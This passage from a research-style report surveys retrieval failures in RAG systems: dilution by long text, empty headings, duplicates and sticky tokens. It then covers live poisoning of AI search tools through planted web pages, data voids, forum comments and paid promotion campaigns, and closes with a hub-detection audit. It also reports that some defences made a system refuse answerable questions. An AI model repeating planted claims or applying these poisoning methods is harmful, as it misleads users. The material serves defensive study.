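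Filtering can make a blocker more effective. When Prompt-Guard screened the retrieved passages instead of new uploads, TabooRAG's success on MS MARCO rose from 68.5% to 71.2%. Li and colleagues explain that a filter may remove useful passages and keep the blocker, which leaves the generator with less evidence against it. Other defences can also make a system refuse questions. In the benchmark's Natural Questions test without a defence, Phantom's passages did not reach the top five and blocked nothing. The system declined 14% of questions when it used a defence called RobustRAG and 30% when it rephrased the questions. The defences themselves therefore probably caused many of these refusals, which an evaluation that counted only false answers would miss.

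## How do badly written documents crowd out good ones?

Gold passages can also drop out of the top-k without an attack. A passage's score depends on its length, layout and spelling as well as its content, so a careless document can outrank a careful one. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these effects separately.

### Pairs of documents that differ in one trait

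Fayyaz and colleagues built their test documents from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked facts as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns each triple into a question, in this case "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" The annotations show which sentences contain the name, the answer, both or neither, so the researchers could assemble two documents that differed in only one trait and compare their scores.

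| Trait | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence, then the rest of the article |
| Position | Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end |
| Wording | Name written as in the question | A longer form of the same name |
| Repetition | Two extra sentences that repeat the name | Two extra sentences without the name |

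Both documents in each of these pairs contained the answer, and the retrievers consistently scored the first one higher. To measure how consistently, Fayyaz and colleagues used a paired t-test on 250 questions per trait:

t = d̄ / (σ / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference between the two scores, σ is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is 250. If the trait had no effect, t would be outside ±1.97 only 5% of the time. A large t means the difference is consistent across questions, but it does not show how many places a document would gain in the ranking. Dividing t by √250, or about 15.8, gives the average difference in standard deviations. For wording, t was between 13.3 and 17.2 on the six main retrievers, so the average difference was roughly one standard deviation.

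Length, wording and position had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. A fifth test compared an opening sentence that contained both the name and the answer with one that contained only the name. Most retrievers scored the document with the answer higher, though often less consistently than they favored the traits in the table. Contriever scored the document without the answer higher.

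These tests do not show how often each trait causes a real error. Fayyaz and colleagues also examined 60 retrieval failures by hand and found a long document in 33 of them, a missing answer in 19 and a differently written name in 11. Position played a part in only two. Length and position both had strong effects in the controlled tests, but this small sample suggests that length does more damage in practice.

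### How one vector dilutes a long text

An embedding model computes a vector for each token, then pools these vectors into one for the whole passage. Contriever and its fine-tuned version average the token vectors. The other four main retrievers use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, which the model learns to fill with information from the other tokens.

The effect of length is easiest to see with averaging. Suppose a passage has n tokens, of which m belong to the sentence with the answer. Let e be the average vector of those m tokens and o the average vector of the rest. The passage vector p and its score against a question q are:

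p = (m/n)·e + (1 − m/n)·o

q · p = (m/n)(q · e) + (1 − m/n)(q · o)

In an invented case where q · e is 0.9 and q · o is 0.1, a 20-token answer sentence scores 0.9 by itself. In a 200-token passage, it makes up a tenth of the average, and the passage's score falls to 0.18. In an 800-token passage, the default length in OpenAI's file search, the score is 0.12. A short text that mentions the right name without answering the question could easily score higher.

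Real models are more complicated, because each token's vector also depends on the surrounding text, and tokens contribute unequally to a marker vector. But Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers with either kind of pooling scored short texts higher. They attribute this to a "pollution effect", in which unrelated text weakens the evidence in the vector.

### A document without the answer wins

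Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the traits. One document repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence that mentioned the name but not the answer. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", it gave the game's title three times and stated that the game had received mixed reviews. The other contained the answer, surrounded by unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria.

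The six main retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs. ColBERT and the eight-billion-parameter ReasonIR-8B, both more elaborate models, did little better, at 7.6% and 8.0%.

These pairs are an extreme case, since few real documents surround one useful sentence with eight about something else. In an ordinary search of Natural Questions, the same retrievers had a Recall@10 of 0.68 to 0.75, except for the untuned Contriever, which had 0.41. The experiment shows that containing an answer adds too little to a document's score to offset several faults at once.

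To measure the effect on answers, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the documents directly to two generators. With the document that contained the answer, GPT-4o mini answered 88.0% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 93.6%. With the document that lacked it, accuracy fell slightly below the level without any document, because the models sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information. When the researchers added a false answer to that document, performance was 34% worse than with no document.

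Rewording the question helps when the traits occur separately. *Masking or Mitigating?*, by Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, tested five ways of rewording questions on six retrievers. Simply having a language model rewrite the question reduced the four effects by 54% overall, but it failed when several occurred together.

### An empty heading that repeats the question

Help pages often yield short passages that match the words of a question but don't answer it. Suppose a user asks "How do I cancel my subscription?" and the help site has a heading with exactly those words. The software has split the page between the heading and the paragraph below it, so each is a separate passage. All but the first two scores in this example are invented.

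| Place | Passage | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How do I cancel my subscription?" (heading, website) | 1.00 |
| 2 | "How do I cancel my subscription?" (heading, mobile site) | 1.00 |
| 3 | "Cancel subscription, Billing, Contact us" (menu) | 0.88 |
| 4 | "Why was my subscription cancelled?" (heading) | 0.83 |
| 5 | "Manage your subscription" (heading) | 0.79 |
| 6 | "Open Settings, choose Billing and select End plan. Access continues until the end of the month." | 0.74 |

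If the system embeds questions and passages in the same way, a heading identical to the question has the same vector and a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible value. No answer can outrank it, however well written. The paragraph in sixth place scores lower partly because its author left out "cancel" and "subscription", which a human reader would already know from the heading. With k = 5, the generator receives two copies of the question, a menu and two other headings.

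In the attack experiments by Zou and colleagues, planted copies of the question filled all five places, which supports the first half of this example. Storing each heading with its paragraph would remove the empty passages and add the missing words to the paragraph.

### Query words in unrelated text

Spammers once filled web pages with search terms to reach the top of the results. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested whether this works on embedding models. They put a question at the start of random MS MARCO passages about something else, then counted how often the altered passages ranked in the top five of the whole collection. They also tried inserting only the question's keywords, and tried replacing the random passages with meaningless scrambled words.

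| Retriever | Question once | Question twice | Question three times | Keywords three times | Question three times, scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6% | 28.5% | 42.9% | 19.4% | 74.6% |
| BGE-large | 1.4% | 19.6% | 34.0% | 15.1% | 73.4% |
| E5, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 31.3% | 46.8% | 31.8% | 53.4% |
| E5, not fine-tuned | 18.4% | 28.7% | 37.5% | 13.2% | 72.2% |
| Arctic-base | 4.3% | 34.8% | 42.5% | 24.7% | 63.3% |

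A single copy of the question seldom lifted an unrelated passage into the top five, but repeating it often did. Such repetition can also happen by accident. A web page may repeat its title in the browser tab, the navigation path and the main heading, and careless text extraction keeps all three. If the title resembles a common question, the resulting passage looks much like the ones Tamber and Lin made on purpose.

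Scrambled passages ranked higher than coherent ones, possibly because they had no subject of their own to compete with the inserted question. Menus and lists of links also lack a single subject, so they could also rank higher than coherent passages.

Rerankers do not reliably correct the order. When one copy of the question was added to a random passage, four rerankers placed that passage in the top five of about 100 candidates for 8.5% to 36.9% of questions. With three copies, the range was 42.5% to 61.2%. Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o to grade relevance, and it almost never accepted these passages, but grading every candidate with a large model costs much more than reranking.

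Classifiers trained to recognise inserted text also mistook some ordinary bad writing for it. Tamber and Lin trained one classifier on random insertions and another on hateful ones. In FiQA, a collection of informal posts about finance, the classifiers flagged 3.2% and 12.6% of clean passages respectively, compared with at most 1.5% in the other collections. Tamber and Lin suspect that coarse language in the posts caused these errors. An operator who removed every flagged passage would therefore lose some genuine forum answers.

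### Boilerplate around a good answer

Cookie notices, menus and legal disclaimers also harm passages that do contain an answer. The closest measurement comes from another experiment, in which Tamber and Lin added one unrelated sentence to the best passage for each question and put the altered version into the corpus beside the original.

The altered passage reached the top five for 33% to 66% of questions, depending on the retriever, when the sentence was at the start, and for 54% to 84% when it was at the end. Putting two unrelated sentences at the start reduced the range to 16% to 39%. *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* also reports that the position of promotional text in a document affects how much it lowers the document's rank. When software extracts text from a page, menus and notices often come first, where they hurt the page's ranking most.

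These figures probably overstate the loss from one line of boilerplate in a typical corpus. MS MARCO passages average about 58 words, so one sentence is a large share of the text. The unaltered original also stayed in the corpus and could take one of the five places. If every page has the same header, all their scores drop and the order may change little. Pages are most at risk when they have long headers and the corpus also holds cleaner text on the same subject.

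### Copies that fill the top five

Near-duplicates take up several places with the same information. If two passages have vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, their scores against any question of length 1 can differ by at most:

√(2 − 2c)

For c = 0.999, the limit is about 0.045, and the actual difference will usually be smaller, so copies tend to appear next to each other in the ranking. If a company publishes the same notice on five regional sites and the notice scores well, its copies can fill all of the top five results.

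Duplicates do no harm when one of them fully answers the question, but they do when the question requires several facts or the copied text does not answer it. They can also spread errors, because generators repeat a plain false claim more often when more of the retrieved documents contain it. A reranker that scores passages one at a time will not help, since it gives near-identical texts near-identical scores. This argument rests on arithmetic and on the experiments with planted passages, which do not show how often duplicates crowd out answers in ordinary corpora.

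### Old editions of the same rule

An old edition of a document is a near-duplicate of the current one with a wrong value. Two editions of a safety rule may differ only in one measurement and a date, so their embeddings are almost the same. The similarity score does not account for which edition is in force. The retriever may pass both to the generator, or only the older one if its wording is closer to the question.

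*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis (He, 2026), tested a system that combined ordinary passages with a knowledge graph. The corpus held the Approved Documents, the British government's guidance on meeting its building regulations. The government amends this guidance over time, so several official editions of the same provision can coexist.

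Two of the 150 test questions asked which legal instrument a value belongs to. The system did not name the governing instrument for either question with any of the three versions of the index that He tested. An engineer who trusted such an answer could cite a rule that does not apply, even if the number were right. Two questions on one system are too few to estimate how common the error is.

He also planted invented amendment notices, and the system repeated them in all 18 answers that the thesis examined, including many that also gave the correct value. The system therefore did not distinguish a real change in the rules from a text that only claimed to be one. The tone of the answers also gave little warning of errors. When He poisoned the corpus with false values, accuracy among the questions that the system answered fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers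 fell by only 4.3 points.

Deleting an old edition may not stop a graph-based system from using it. In one experiment, He's filter withheld the passages of a genuine amendment, but the amendment's wording still reached the generator in 14 of 16 measurable cases. The wording came from descriptions that the software had written into the graph without recording their source document. A deleted edition could stay in use in the same way until the operator rebuilds the graph.

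### Passages cut off from their subject

Splitting a document into shorter passages reduces dilution, but it can separate a fact from the name that a question contains. A manual may name a pump, the X200, on its first page and state on its tenth that "it needs new seals every six months". If the tenth page becomes a separate passage, it no longer shows which pump it describes. A question about the X200 may then retrieve the introduction, which repeats the name, and miss the maintenance interval.

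Fayyaz and colleagues did not test this fault, because every answer sentence in their experiments also contained the name. Their results suggest that it could be serious, because when they broke the scores down by token, matches with the name contributed more to a passage's score than the answer did.

Splitting documents can also disrupt poisoning attacks. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier attacks worked only when documents were too short for the software to split. A split can separate the sentence that gets a planted document retrieved from the claim meant to change the answer. Researchers who use collections of very short documents therefore miss one way that both good and poisoned text can fail.

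### Misspelled names

An embedding model divides words into tokens, and a spelling error can change the tokens completely. In one failure that Fayyaz and colleagues examined, "esteban gomez" in the question did not match "estevao gomes" in the document, although both referred to the same explorer. A misspelling lowers the gold passage's score but not the score of an irrelevant passage with the expected spelling.

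Their test of names gives a rough idea of the effect's size, but it used recognised alternatives, such as "NYC" and "New York City", rather than typing errors. Hybrid search offers limited protection, since a lexical retriever does not match a misspelled word to the correct spelling. A misspelling does the most harm in a rare name, because the rest of the question may fit hundreds of other passages equally well.

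### Sticky tokens

*Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sticky tokens" for fragments of text that distort similarity scores far more than ordinary words do. When someone inserts a sticky token into a text several times, the text's similarity to other texts moves towards the average similarity between the embedding model's own token vectors, which is about 0.8 in one version of Sentence-T5. The text's similarity to unrelated questions therefore tends to rise, while its similarity to closely matching questions can fall.

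Chen and colleagues found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models, including the Romanian word "lucrarea". About 7% were special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, and 22% contained characters outside the English alphabet. Faulty text extraction or encoding could plausibly leave such tokens in a corpus, although the researchers inserted them on purpose in their experiments.

The table gives retrieval scores on two scientific collections, first without insertions, then with ordinary tokens and then with sticky ones.

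| Embedding model | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-base | 45.8 / 44.6 / 26.8 | 28.6 / 28.5 / 13.7 |
| Instructor-base | 57.9 / 57.7 / 43.5 | 30.8 / 29.8 / 23.1 |
| E5-base | 71.9 / 71.4 / 71.0 | 37.1 / 37.2 / 37.0 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | 73.9 / 74.5 / 72.6 | 37.6 / 37.7 / 37.8 |

Sticky tokens cut the NFCorpus score of Sentence-T5-base by more than half but hardly affected the scores of E5-base and UAE-Large-V1. In Sentence-T5-base, the other tokens in a text gave the sticky one an unusually large weight, so it contributed far more to the final vector than its share of the text would suggest.

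Some passages are natural hubs because their vectors lie near a centroid. Sticky tokens are different, since Chen and colleagues define them by their effect on similarity scores and did not measure whether the altered texts moved towards the average embedding. A passage with sticky tokens could still be retrieved for many unrelated questions if its similarity scores move towards a value that few other passages exceed.

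### Machine-written text

A corpus may also fill up with text written by language models. This text is usually fluent, complete and worded much like common questions. Researchers disagree about whether retrievers favour it because a machine wrote it, and another experiment by Tamber and Lin shows why the question is hard to answer.

Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o to write perfectly relevant passages for each question. They put an unrelated sentence at the start of each passage and compared these passages with the best corpus passages, altered in the same way. The generated passages of about 50 words ranked first for 6% to 35% of questions, compared with 3% to 10% for the corpus passages. Tamber and Lin suggest that coherent, complete text scores better.

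The comparison favoured the generated passages in two ways. GPT-4o was given the question before writing them, whereas the people who wrote the corpus passages did not know it. Each altered corpus passage also had to outrank its own unaltered original to come first, while the generated passages had no original to compete with. The generated passages' advantage was much less consistent in the top five, where two retrievers returned them clearly more often, two showed almost no difference and one returned them less often. A fair test would compare human and machine passages with the same facts, length and overlap with the question.

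Machine-written text can crowd out better sources even if retrievers don't rank it higher for being machine-written. A language model can produce a page for every likely question at little cost, and each page may repeat the question in its title and opening sentence. Those pages would rank well for the same reasons as the empty heading, whether or not their claims are true.

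## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Journalists and researchers have published false pages on the open web, and commercial AI search tools have repeated them, sometimes within a day. These live tests are the strongest evidence because the testers know which text is new and when it went up. Reports of real campaigns show that people are trying to influence the answers, but outsiders can rarely tell which text caused which answer. Claims by marketing firms that sell visibility in AI answers are even weaker evidence, since the firms profit from appearing effective. All the cases here involve the public web, where anyone can publish, rather than companies' private files.

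### Two invented stories on personal websites

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had got AI tools to describe him as a champion hot-dog eater. He had published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which cited an invented contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American, in the interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that a source had tipped him off that changing what ChatGPT, Gemini or AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of Google's results) tell people could be as easy as publishing a blog post. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day all three were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

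Lily Ray, a search-optimisation specialist who worked with Germain on the tests, describes doing something similar in *The AI Slop Loop*. In January 2026, she published an AI-generated article on her blog about a Google ranking update that never happened, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". AI Overviews presented the story as fact within 24 hours.

Retrieval is almost certainly the cause in both cases, because a day is too short for a company to train and release a model on a new page. Germain gives the same explanation. As Futurism summarises it, the trick works when a tool searches the web for something its training data lacks. Two successes don't establish a success rate, though, and the subjects were easy. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that, according to Google's figures, practically nobody searched for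 Germain's topic, which made it easy to dominate.

### A made-up concept on ten search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how often this works. They tested ten AI search tools, four from the English-language web (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and "Google AI"; they don't specify which Google product) and six from the Chinese-language web. They first asked 120 questions and recorded which sites each tool cited. Of each tool's ten most-cited sites, between six and ten accepted posts from ordinary users.

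They then published articles on nine of the sites that the tools often cited and where new accounts could post, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese media site Sohu. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* lists the three topics: an invented concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names and numbers. Before posting, the researchers checked that these details did not already appear in the tools' answers or in ordinary web searches. Any that appeared in an answer afterwards had almost certainly come from the posts.

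The table covers the week after publication. Its percentages include only the tools that cited a post on that topic, and only their answers from the day of the first citation onwards.

| Topic | Tools that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

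These percentages look high partly because they exclude the tools that did not use the posts. Over the whole week and all ten tools, 176 of 1,004 answers cited a post and 75 contained a planted detail. Assuming the answers were spread evenly over the topics, about 39% of answers on the concept cited a post, compared with 9% on the keyboard and 5% on junior programmers.

An answer can also link to a post without using its claims. On the invented concept, Perplexity cited the posts in 13 of 35 answers and never repeated a planted detail. Grok cited them in 30 of 32 answers and repeated a detail in 17. ChatGPT cited them in 7 of 20 answers and Google AI in 15 of 33, and each repeated planted details in two answers. DeepSeek cited nothing on any of the topics.

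Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including products, places and food, and put one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. For nine of the ten topics, at least one answer cited a post or contained a planted detail. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a planted detail.

### Why two of the topics did worse

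The results for the keyboard and the junior programmers may have been weaker because of the topic, the amount of competing text or the type of question. All three changed together, so Liu and colleagues do not say which was responsible.

Competition from other pages is the obvious explanation for the junior programmers, since people had already written a great deal about them. It may also explain the keyboard, even though the keyboard was as new to the web as the invented concept. Shoppers' questions were used for the keyboard: which product suits a purpose, how it compares with others and whether to buy it. Many pages about real keyboards match such questions, so an invented name probably removes the competition only when the question is about that name alone.

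The ten follow-up topics were also invented, so they show that the method works on more than one made-up subject, but not whether a post can prevail over existing coverage. Marketplace, an American radio programme, mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real products. That would be a harder test than a made-up contest, because real deodorants already have plenty of pages about them, but the programme's one-sentence mention is weak evidence that it happened.

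### One well-placed page against forty

Liu and colleagues also compared sites by writing five pairs of matching articles about little-known places. They published one article from each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. On the best of the other sites, it took 20 posts before any tool used one. The researchers also published 40 posts on a WordPress site that they hosted themselves, and no tool cited any of them within a week.

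This seems to contradict Germain and Ray, who each needed only one article on a personal site. The likely difference is that search engines were already indexing their sites. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* with three kinds of site: an old domain that search engines index automatically, a new one that the researchers had indexed manually, and a new one that search engines had to find. They published one page on each of 56 subjects about which little reliable text existed, then put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

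The planted page appeared in 31% of all answers, nearly always with a link. Pages on the first two kinds of site appeared in 42.3% of answers, so those on the undiscovered domains must have appeared much less often. Sceptical questions reduced the success rate only slightly. Of the answers that cited or used the planted page, 26.8% included a warning.

Deleting a false page does not immediately remove it from the answers. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, still cited the deleted posts about the invented concept on each of those four days, perhaps because it was using cached copies or an index it had not yet refreshed.

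### Why data voids favour an attacker

A data void is a set of search terms for which little or no content exists. The term comes from work on ordinary search engines by Golebiewski and boyd, who described five ways to exploit such gaps. Guerra and colleagues adapted all five to AI search:

- Breaking news: people search before reliable reports exist. After the shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims that blamed left-wing groups were online before any official information.
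- New terms: the attacker coins a phrase and writes the only pages about it.
- Outdated terms: reputable writers have stopped using a phrase that people still search for.
- Fragmented concepts: two phrases for one subject lead to different sets of pages, and the attacker fills one of them.
- Problematic queries: the question contains a false or hateful premise that reputable sources rarely address directly.

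A data void helps the attacker at both stages of RAG. During retrieval, a planted passage needs only a modest score to enter the top-k, as experiments by Chang and colleagues showed. The generator then has no gold passage that contradicts it.

An attack can succeed much more often when gold passages are missing. Suppose, as before, that it succeeds on 95% of questions with no gold passage in the context and on 30% of the rest. On well-covered subjects, where perhaps 20% of questions lack a gold passage, it succeeds 43% of the time. In a void where 90% lack one, it succeeds 88.5% of the time with the same text and generator.

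The attacker still has to get people to ask about the void. Guerra and colleagues give the example of an invented supplement, "Ulvexa". Someone praises it in a parents' forum and tells the others to look it up, and a parent then asks an AI tool whether Ulvexa is safe for children. The researchers began their experiments at that question, assuming that the forum post had worked. They did not count broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children. The 31% therefore applies to users who already use the attacker's words and doesn't show how many people an attacker could reach.

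### Planted comments on busy pages

An attacker can comment on a page that search tools already use instead of trying to get a new page noticed. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They tested deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing a restaurant. The agents often retrieved the same forum thread or video page for differently worded questions, and one product-comparison video came up for 11 questions. An attacker who comments on such a page doesn't need to know exactly what a user will ask.

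The researchers simulated the attack because they considered it unethical to post false recommendations online. Their software added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to a search result before the agent received it. With one altered page per topic, the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of the reports, depending on the agent.

The simulation put the planted words into the snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows for each result. This made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because a real attacker cannot choose what the snippet contains. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added a longer text to the end of whole Reddit threads and altered three pages per topic. The name still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports, although the planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. All three agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and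 small model by 2026 standards, so a stronger model might give different results.

For commercial products, the researchers could only count citations. Pages on sites such as Reddit and YouTube made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748 citations) of those cited by OpenAI Deep Research. Both products may have read other such pages without citing them, but the gap suggests that a planted comment would reach Gemini Deep Research users much more often than OpenAI Deep Research users.

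After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said people were already trying to plant such comments. The moderators also changed how they moderate. Their account is the best evidence in this report of attempts by real attackers, though it doesn't show whether any tool repeated the comments. Zhang and colleagues estimated the possible harm with another simulation, using 460 questions based on posts in such forums. In 10% of its reports, the agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

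*Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports Reddit's response. The company said that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove that a human is behind them. Reddit does seem harder to post on from a new account than most sites. When Liu and colleagues tried this on 22 platforms, Reddit was among the few with a serious obstacle, because many of its forums require a reputation score and are strict about deleting posts.

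Moderation can also fail for a long time. Zhang and colleagues recall that one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history, and nobody noticed them for more than a decade. A comment can do harm even without an attacker, as when AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

### A $14 campaign

A small industry sells visibility in AI answers under the name "generative engine optimisation". Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, which advertised prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month and claimed up to 800 clients. Most offered to monitor AI answers and write content, and at least three offered to post it across forums and media sites. The advertisements don't prove that the services work.

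To test one such service, the researchers paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote a research technique they had invented. Within 28 minutes, the vendor put 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the planted terms, which had not appeared in any of its answers before the purchase. The posts came from established accounts that had previously written about unrelated commercial subjects, which suggests that the vendor also uses the accounts for other customers.

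The record of this purchase covers every step from payment to answer, which reports of real campaigns usually can't do. But the test involved only one purchase and one tool, and the subject had no competing pages, so it doesn't show whether a customer could pay to outrank real competitors.

### The Pravda dispute

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites whose claims have turned up in chatbot answers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, examined chatbots in 2025 and interpreted this repetition as the result of deliberate seeding. But Alyukov and colleagues, whose study is cited by Guerra and colleagues, attribute the presence of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to data voids, not to disinformation flooding the web.

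The two readings are partly compatible, since the operators may well intend to influence chatbots and still succeed only on questions that nobody else has written about. They differ on whether the number of articles matters. If it does, chatbots should repeat the network's claims even on well-covered subjects, and do so more often as the network publishes more. If the claims spread because of a lack of other sources, repetition should drop once a few reliable pages address the same claim, however many articles the network publishes.

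Researchers could test this by recording the pages that a chatbot retrieves for each question and counting the reliable ones. They could also ask the same questions before and after fact-checkers publish on a claim. If a claim persists with web search switched off, it probably comes from the training data. An auditor who starts from the network's own false claims will find many voids, because reputable sites seldom discuss obscure falsehoods. Sampling questions that people really ask would instead show how often users encounter the network.

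Tools cited the Sohu posts by Liu and colleagues 24 times for a topic with one article and 128 times for a topic with 20. Volume therefore seems to help, although each number of articles was tested on a different invented topic. All the topics were voids, so the experiment can't show whether volume also works against reliable coverage. None of these tests would reveal the operators' intentions, which would have to be established from other evidence, such as internal documents.

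### What the search companies did

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policy. Search Engine Land's comparison of the two versions shows that the old text defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems "into ranking content highly". Google's current policy also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land reports that the change added no new rules and that Google said it wanted to clarify that the existing rules also apply to AI answers.

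The policy forbids what Germain and Ray did, but it may be hard to enforce against a single page. Most of the practices it describes, such as buying links or generating pages in bulk, leave patterns that software can look for, but one false article on a personal site leaves hardly any. Companies can also withdraw individual answers. Gizmodo reports that Google removed some AI Overviews in January 2026 after *The Guardian* found inaccurate health information in them, though that information may not have been planted.

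Guerra and colleagues reported a different weakness to OpenAI. ChatGPT's interface revealed the detailed search queries it ran in the background, and an attacker could use them to decide what to write on a page.

On ordinary subjects, Google's choice of sources looks better than the live tests might suggest. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 (WashU, 2026). They found that the sites AI Overviews cited had higher credibility scores on average than those on the first page of ordinary results, and fewer of them carried user-written content. The cited pages contradicted or did not support about 11% of the claims in the summaries, so a summary can be wrong even when its sources are accurate.

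The audit doesn't contradict the live tests, because it looked at trending topics, which many outlets write about at once and which are therefore close to the opposite of a data void. Of the sites that AI Overviews cited, 29.8% were not on the first page of results for the same search, which indicates that Google picks sources for its summaries in a separate process. Google may therefore not be able to keep a page out of the summary just by pushing it down the ordinary results.

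## What does an audit of over-retrieved passages reveal?

Someone who tests a public search tool sees only its answers and citations, but the operator of a RAG system can log every passage the retriever returns and look for over-retrieved passages, or hubs. A hub may be a passage that an attacker planted to be retrieved for many questions. It may also be a menu, a copied notice or a page that many users need, so someone has to read it before deciding what to do.

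Common quality checks do not test for hubs. *Re:CAP* (2026) points out that RAGAS and ARES, two popular evaluation tools, score the answer and the retrieved passages but cannot detect what the retriever failed to return. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) adds that a system can score well on average across a set of test questions while repeatedly retrieving the same few passages. An audit counts retrievals over many queries, so it shows which passages the retriever overuses and underuses without anyone having to label the correct answers first.

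### Choosing the queries

User logs are the most realistic source of queries, but popular questions recur in them. If 300 customers ask about opening hours, the passage that answers them gets 300 hits without being a hub. Counting each distinct question once removes most of this effect, though paraphrases remain. Logs also contain few questions about less popular subjects, and a new system has no logs.

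*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from Cisco that can use stored embeddings as queries. In the paper's tests, half the queries were randomly chosen documents, which reflect what the corpus mostly contains, and half were the centres of document clusters, which ensure that smaller subjects are included. The tool can add real queries where they exist.

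Real queries are worth adding to an audit because questions and documents often occupy different parts of the embedding space. An audit that used only documents as queries could underestimate how often real questions retrieve a hub aimed at the centre of the question embeddings, like some of those that Li and colleagues planted.

To fill gaps in the query set, Kim and colleagues propose having a language model write new questions after each round, aimed at the passages that no query has retrieved yet. When they chose among existing questions by the same principle, they reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as with a random order.

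### From counts to scores

The audit runs every query and counts how often each passage x appears in the top k. This is its k-occurrence, N_k(x). To find unusually high counts, the audit compares each one with the median:

z(x) = (N_k(x) − median) / max(1.4826 × MAD, floor)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the counts from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation when the counts follow a normal distribution.

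An ordinary z-score uses the mean and standard deviation, and a large hub inflates both. In the earlier example, where one of ten passages takes all ten places, that passage is only three standard deviations above the mean. The median and the MAD are both 0, so the floor is needed to prevent a division by zero. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026), a study of screening new documents for hubs, sets the floor at the smallest step its measure can take. For plain counts, that step is one hit, which gives the passage a z of 10.

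The floor matters most in large corpora. When passages far outnumber places in the results, most passages have no hits, so the median and the MAD are 0 and the floor alone sets the scale of the scores.

Habler and colleagues compare a score of 6 to an event with a probability of about one in 500 million under a normal distribution. This comparison is misleading because retrieval counts are strongly skewed even without an attack, so ordinary passages often have scores that would be nearly impossible under a normal distribution.

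The next step is to measure whether a passage's hits come from one subject or many. The audit sorts the queries into C clusters, calculates the share p_c of the passage's hits that comes from each cluster, and computes the normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ p_c log p_c) / log C

H is 0 if all of a passage's hits come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from all clusters. With 20 clusters, a passage whose hits are split equally between two has an H of 0.23. A passage with a single hit always has an H of 0, so the measure is informative only for passages with many hits.

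A hub can go unnoticed when its hits are split among duplicates. Ten copies with 40 hits each may look unremarkable separately, but together they appear for up to 400 queries. The audit should group near-identical passages and count the queries that return any member of the group. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that identical passages arise when different documents contain the same text or when an index stores one text under several identifiers. Software can find these by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Finding passages that share only some sentences requires comparing embeddings.

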